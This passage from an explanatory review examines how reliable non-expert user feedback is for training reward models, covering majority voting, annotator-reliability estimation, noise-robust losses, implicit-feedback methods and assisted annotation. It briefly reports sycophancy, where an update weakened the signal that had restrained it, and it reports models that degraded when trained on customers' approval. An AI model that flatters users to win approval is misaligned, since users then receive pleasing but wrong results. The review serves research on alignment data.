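That drop overstates the effect of the customers' mistakes. Models trained only on true successes also got worse, falling from 23% to 13%, perhaps because about three quarters of their training data was about flights. With three runs of each kind, the difference between that 13% and the 4% for models trained on customers' reactions could be chance. The smaller model ended slightly higher when trained on customers' reactions (15%) than on true outcomes (13%). The clearest evidence that the mistakes did harm comes from the larger model's flight tasks, where all three runs trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on customers'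 reactions averaged 2%.

### When approval improves a model

Users' reactions did improve models in other cases. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, plain verdicts from users who could see the purchase raised the average score from 14 to about 40 after at most seven lessons per run. Both methods based on such verdicts did better than letting the model judge its own work, though the model learned little in a few runs. Outside simulations, eBay shoppers' search terms modestly improved translations of product titles, although the shoppers' star ratings had not, and remarks that users volunteered in chats helped a model suit individual users.

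Three conditions seem to separate these cases from the failures. First, users have to be able to check what the developer wants to improve. A shopper can see whether the right shoes are in the basket, but an airline customer can't see whether the database has changed. Second, the reaction has to be about the result, unlike a thank-you for trying or a thumbs-up at a farewell. Third, training can't rely on approval alone. OpenAI's main reward signal restrained sycophancy until the update weakened that signal, Meta kept the annotators' comparisons as its main reward, and training on volunteered remarks worked much less well without a reward model to filter the rewritten answers.

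No study varied all three of these conditions while keeping everything else the same. Kongsilp's comparison comes closest for the first two, but the shop and the customer-service test differ in much more than what the user can see. The evidence for the third comes largely from two companies' descriptions of their own products.

Users can sometimes check an outcome only later. Kongsilp proposes learning from what people do afterwards, such as returning an item or cancelling a booking, because they don't do these things out of politeness. The proposal is untested, and it depends on users noticing that something went wrong. For example, a customer who never knew about a discount code won't ask the shop owner why she didn't get one.

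## What makes feedback from non-experts better data?

Asking more people reduces random error but not the other faults in the data, so each remedy has to suit its fault:

| Fault | Remedy | Who has tried it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Several judgments of each item | Crowd workers, students | Fewer items for the same money |
| Careless raters | More weight for reliable people | Students, simulated users | Unusual tastes can look careless |
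| Silent users | An estimate of how likely each user was to react | Simulated users only | Assumptions that the clicks can't confirm |
| Questions people can't answer | "Cannot tell" and separate checks | Crowd workers and experts, for separate checks | Longer forms |
| Faults people can't see | Tools, model-written help, experts | Paid annotators | The helper's errors reach everyone |

### Repeated judgments

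Suppose three people judge a pair independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784$$

The majority vote is correct 83.7% of the time with five people and 87.4% of the time with seven. Voting seems to have helped in this way with the TikTok hate-speech labels, where the crowd's majority agreed closely with an expert.

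Majority voting lowers accuracy on items that most people get wrong. If each person has a 35% chance of spotting that the more confidently worded answer is false, a majority vote of three people is right 28% of the time, and a vote of five is right 24% of the time.

Repeats also use up labels that could have gone to new pairs. By the earlier formula for noisy comparisons, three judgments with 70% accuracy carry up to 0.36 bits if each concerns a different pair, while the majority verdict from three judgments on the same pair carries 0.25 bits. A reward model learns from many pairs and averages out some of the errors, so labeling more pairs once is often better for training. Repeats are more useful in test data, where each wrong label produces a wrong score. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on the reasoning of reward models, used three annotators per item in an evaluation-only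 dataset and reviewed their disagreements.

Some developers go further and keep only the pairs on which everyone agreed. Suppose 80% of people prefer a short answer, 20% prefer a long one, and nobody makes a mistake. Three randomly chosen people will all pick the short answer 51.2% of the time and all pick the long one 0.8% of the time. After filtering, 98.5% of the remaining verdicts favour short answers, and the fitted reward gap has tripled from 1.39 to 4.16. Losing almost all trace of what a fifth of people prefer is tolerable if the question has a right answer, but for matters of taste or values, those preferences are part of what the developer was trying to measure.

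### Working out who is reliable

A majority vote counts careful and careless annotators equally. Wong and Tan weighted students' votes using questions with known answers, but a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 doesn't require such questions.

The Dawid–Skene method first treats the majority verdicts as provisional answers. It estimates each annotator's error rates against those answers, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators who seem to make fewer errors. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle, which makes it an expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. The method estimates a separate error rate for each possible true answer, so an annotator who approves everything doesn't look reliable merely because most items are good.

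A simple case shows how agreement can reveal accuracy. If annotator i is right with probability a_i, and mistakes are independent, annotators i and j agree with probability

$$a_i a_j + (1-a_i)(1-a_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + c_i c_j), \qquad c_i = 2a_i - 1$$

Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of pairs, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. Then c₁c₂ is 0.48, c₁c₃ is 0.16 and c₂c₃ is 0.12. Multiplying 0.48 by 0.16 and dividing by 0.12 gives c₁² = 0.64, so c₁ is 0.8 and annotator 1 is right 90% of the time. The other two are right 80% and 60% of the time. A majority vote of the three would be right 87.6% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow annotator 1 alone.

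The calculation assumes that people do better than chance, since c₁ could otherwise be −0.8. It also assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently. If annotators 2 and 3 both picked whichever SQL query looked tidier, they would agree often, and the method could rate them above an annotator who had read the code.

Several people also have to judge the same items, which rules out most end users, who judge answers to their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way around this for products that occasionally show users two answers. The answers come from two different models, one known to be stronger. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, user j picks it with probability

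$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\,\big(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

where η_j is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always judges carefully. With μ at 0.74, a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50 and a random clicker about 25 times. An EM algorithm uses these counts to estimate how attentive each user probably is, and the developer discards the least attentive users' choices.

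Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users who made 50 comparisons each. The careful choices came from a reward model and the rest were coin tosses. Keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the trained model's win rate over the original by 1 to 6 points in four tests. It had no effect when both answers came from the same model, because careful users then had no stronger model to favour. The method therefore requires showing people some answers that are expected to be worse.

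Real users would be harder to sort. With 5 comparisons instead of 50, the expected counts are 3.7 and 2.5, too close to tell a careful user from a careless one. The statistical model also assumes that all users would favour the stronger model equally often if they paid attention. The shop owner might sincerely prefer the weaker model's plainer answers half the time, and her choices would then look the same as random clicking. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account, but both would require more data about each kind of user.

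### A loss that expects mistakes

A developer can also keep every label and change the reward model's loss. If people reverse a share e of their choices at random, the probability of a recorded choice is a mixture of correct choices and reversed ones. The loss becomes

$$L = -\log\big[(1-e)\,\sigma(\Delta) + e\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

In the earlier example, randomly reversing 20% of the labels left answer A with 74% of them and shrank the fitted reward gap from 2.20 to 1.05. The new loss recovers the original gap and limits how much one bad label can matter. With e at 0.2, a label's loss can't exceed −ln 0.2, or about 1.6, while the ordinary loss keeps growing as the model assigns a higher probability to the opposite answer.

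The developer has to supply e, and can't tell from a set of single choices whether the 26% who chose B made a mistake or preferred B. If they preferred it, the new loss still widens the gap to 2.20 and treats their preference as error. It also amplifies shared mistakes. In the earlier example of a false answer that few people recognize as false, it would increase that answer's lead from 0.60 to 1.06.

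### Allowing for silent users

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address the selection effect in implicit feedback. Their method, ImplicitRM, learns from actions such as copying an answer. A copy suggests that the user liked the answer, but the lack of one is ambiguous. ImplicitRM divides cases into four hidden groups:

| | User likes the answer | User dislikes the answer |
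|---|---|---|
| Inclined to react | Copies it | Doesn't copy it |
| Not inclined to react | Doesn't copy it | Doesn't copy it |

Only one group produces a visible signal. To divide the remaining cases among the other three, ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability ŷ that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates the probability t̂ that the user is inclined to react. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the probability that she liked it anyway is

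$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{not copied}) = \frac{\hat{y}\,(1-\hat{t})}{1-\hat{y}\,\hat{t}}$$

Suppose ŷ is 0.8. People often copy good answers to factual questions, so t̂ might be 0.9 for those, and the formula gives a 29% chance that the user liked an answer they didn't copy. People rarely copy anything in casual conversation, so t̂ might be 0.1, and the chance is 78%. Not copying is therefore a bad sign after a factual question but means almost nothing in conversation. Training counts the uncopied answer as 29% or 78% liked, updates both networks and recalculates the groups. The network that estimates ŷ becomes the reward model.

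Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure is unbiased, meaning that on average its loss equals the loss a developer would get from knowing everyone's true opinion. The proof assumes that the probabilities of the four groups are already correct. This is close to circular, because calculating them requires ŷ, which the reward model is supposed to learn. Only the product of ŷ and t̂ can be determined from the copying rate. A rate of 40% fits both users who like 80% of answers and react half the time and users who like half the answers and react 80% of the time. The two networks are also interchangeable in the equations, so swapping their roles would explain the clicks equally well.

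The method also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, a user's inclination to react doesn't depend on whether she likes the answer, and that nobody copies an answer they dislike. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that accidental clicks break the last assumption. The shop owner would satisfy that assumption and still mislead the developer, because she likes the faulty query when she copies it.

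The experiments used three existing datasets with explicit ratings. The researchers hid some of the positive ratings to imitate silence and checked how well each method predicted the originals. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the true labels that the predictions explain:

| Dataset | Silence counted as dislike | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
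| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

ImplicitRM did best on all three, but earlier methods had already achieved most of the improvement over the first column. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ImplicitRM to refuse harmful requests gave safe replies to 92.6% of one benchmark's prompts, compared with 83.8% when silence counted as dislike and 90.6% with the best earlier method.

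The experiments used simulated users, whose chance of reacting depended on whether the answer was good and not on the kind of request. They therefore left out the difference between factual questions and conversation that motivates the method. A developer with a real product could get firmer evidence by asking a random sample of users for their opinion, which would show directly how many silent users were satisfied. Some of the sampled users would not answer, but the developer would know how many.

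### Questions people can't answer

Suppose 100 people have to choose between the complete query and the faulty one. Thirty understand the difference, and 27 of them choose the complete query. The other 70 judge by tidiness, and only 21 of them choose it. The complete query loses by 48 votes to 52. If people could also answer "cannot tell" and all 70 did, the complete query would win by 27 to 3. If only 40 of the 70 did, and the other 30 still judged by tidiness, it would win by 36 to 24.

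"Cannot tell" should be a separate option from a tie. A tie is a judgment that the answers are equally good, while "cannot tell" is a reason to leave the pair out of training and show it to someone else.

A "cannot tell" option works only if people know when they are guessing. Even professional developers comparing programs often got the comparison wrong without reporting low confidence. People who don't notice a confidently stated falsehood will presumably not press "cannot tell" either. Paid annotators might also press it to save time, so whoever collects the data would need to include some easy items with known answers to catch this.

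Asking people about things they can see may help more. The shop owner who can't tell whether a query is correct can still tell whether every customer she expected is on the list. According to Coyne, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind asked annotators in 2022 about violations of individual rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". Crowd workers have also agreed more about particular types of error than about which answer was better overall.

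*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to answer searches on the social platform RedNote. The annotation form shows the search, the candidate answers and the sources. Annotators score each answer on its own for factual support, safety and format before they compare the answers overall. This order may keep a pleasant overall impression from hiding a factual error, because annotators have already checked for errors.

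Separate scores also give the developer more control over training. Wu and colleagues multiply a general quality score U by a factor B that falls when an answer fails a basic check:

$$R = B \cdot U, \qquad B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1+\delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here s₁ to s_m are the scores on the basic checks, from 0 to 1, and δ is 0.01, which keeps B above zero. If an answer passes one of two checks, fails the other and has a quality score of 0.9, B is about 0.1 and the reward is 0.09. A plain average of the three scores would be 0.63, so a charming answer could make up for a false fact. But the protection weakens as more checks are added. With nine checks and one complete failure, B is still 0.6.

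When RedNote tried the trained model on live searches, the share of sessions in which people spent more than five seconds on the answer rose by 1.03%, and repeated searches fell by 2.81%. Those changes reflect the whole system, which also included new reward models and a new training method. The order of questions is sensible, but its benefit for non-experts is unmeasured, because Wu and colleagues used expert annotators and didn't compare their form with a simpler one.

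Extra questions also reduce the number of responses. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, far fewer ChatGPT users had written a comment than had clicked a thumb. If a longer form raised accuracy from 70% to 80%, each response would carry 0.28 bits instead of 0.12. The developer could then lose a little over half of the respondents and still collect more information, provided that the people who gave up were similar to those who finished. They probably wouldn't be, since people with time or a serious complaint are more likely to finish a long form. Paid annotators are less likely to give up, so long forms suit them better than they suit the shop owner.

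### Help from tools and models

A critique written by a model can help people notice faults they would otherwise miss, because they can check one suspicious claim instead of searching the whole answer for a mistake. In the example of the false answer, 9% of people noticed the falsehood, and the correct answer won only 35% of the votes. If a critique raised the share who noticed to 60%, the correct answer would win 66%.

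Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured the effect of giving annotators more help. The same annotators checked three similar sets of preference pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0:

| What the annotators had | Gain |
|---|---|
| The conversation and both answers | 0.4 |
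| Model-written notes on the task, the qualities to look for and how to judge | 1.1 |
| The notes, search engines, chatbots and a strict checking procedure | 3.2 |

Under the strict procedure, annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could consult chatbots but had to make the final decision themselves. Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the difference between 0.4 and 1.1 could come from the data. The gain of 3.2 is too large to explain that way. The experiment compared procedures, not people, so it doesn't establish that a novice with these tools would match an expert.

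Assistance can also give everyone the same errors. Suppose three people who are each right 70% of the time start following a model that is right 85% of the time. Each of them improves, but adding more people no longer helps because they all make the model's mistakes. A majority vote of seven people working independently, without the model, would do slightly better, at 87.4%. GPT-3.5 misled beginners in a similar way when it invented results for its own faulty programs.

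Wu and colleagues try to limit this by using two groups of annotators. One sees only the search and the answer, and the other also sees the reward system's reasoning and citations. Senior experts settle the cases where the groups disagree. A disagreement can mean that the reasoning misled people or that it revealed a fault the first group missed, and both are worth an expert's time. This method requires a second set of judgments for every item.

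### Dividing the work between people and models

Experts are too expensive to judge everything, so developers have to choose what to send them. Suppose a model labels 80% of pairs correctly. It is confident about 70% of the pairs and gets 95% of those right, but only 45% of the rest. If experts with 90% accuracy label the uncertain pairs instead, overall accuracy rises to 93.5%. If they label the same number of randomly chosen pairs, it rises to only 83%. The benefit depends almost entirely on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy, and experts don't review the pairs it gets wrong with confidence.

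Jha found that models often change their choice when two answers swap places. A developer could easily check for this by asking the model to judge each pair in both orders and sending the inconsistent verdicts to people for review. A "cannot tell" from a user could trigger the same review.

The Skywork project combined human and model labels on a much larger scale. Liu and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets. Annotators labelled a small set under the strict procedure, and the researchers used it to find the kinds of pairs their reward model got wrong. For each mistake, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked data, and several language models labelled those pairs after seeing related human-labelled examples. After eight rounds, which covered about a million pairs, the process continued without people. It kept pairs whose labels matched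 the reward model's predictions and sent many of the others to language models to be relabelled. At the end, 26 million pairs remained.

The human labels mattered a great deal. In a test of one round, filtering by people improved the reward model by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for filtering by language models alone. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the gain from language models alone. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model.

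The best reward model trained only on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Adding discarded pairs with their verdicts reversed raised the average to 88.6, so many of the original verdicts on those pairs were probably wrong, at least by the benchmarks' standards. But over 99% of the pairs contained prompts or answers written by language models, so the results apply to cleaning existing datasets and are only weak evidence about clicks from a product's users.

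Liu and colleagues acknowledge that not every discarded pair was wrong and that fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences. The automatic stage could make this worse because it favours verdicts that match what earlier models had learned. If someone sincerely preferred an unusual answer, the process could treat her choice as an error and train the model on the opposite preference.
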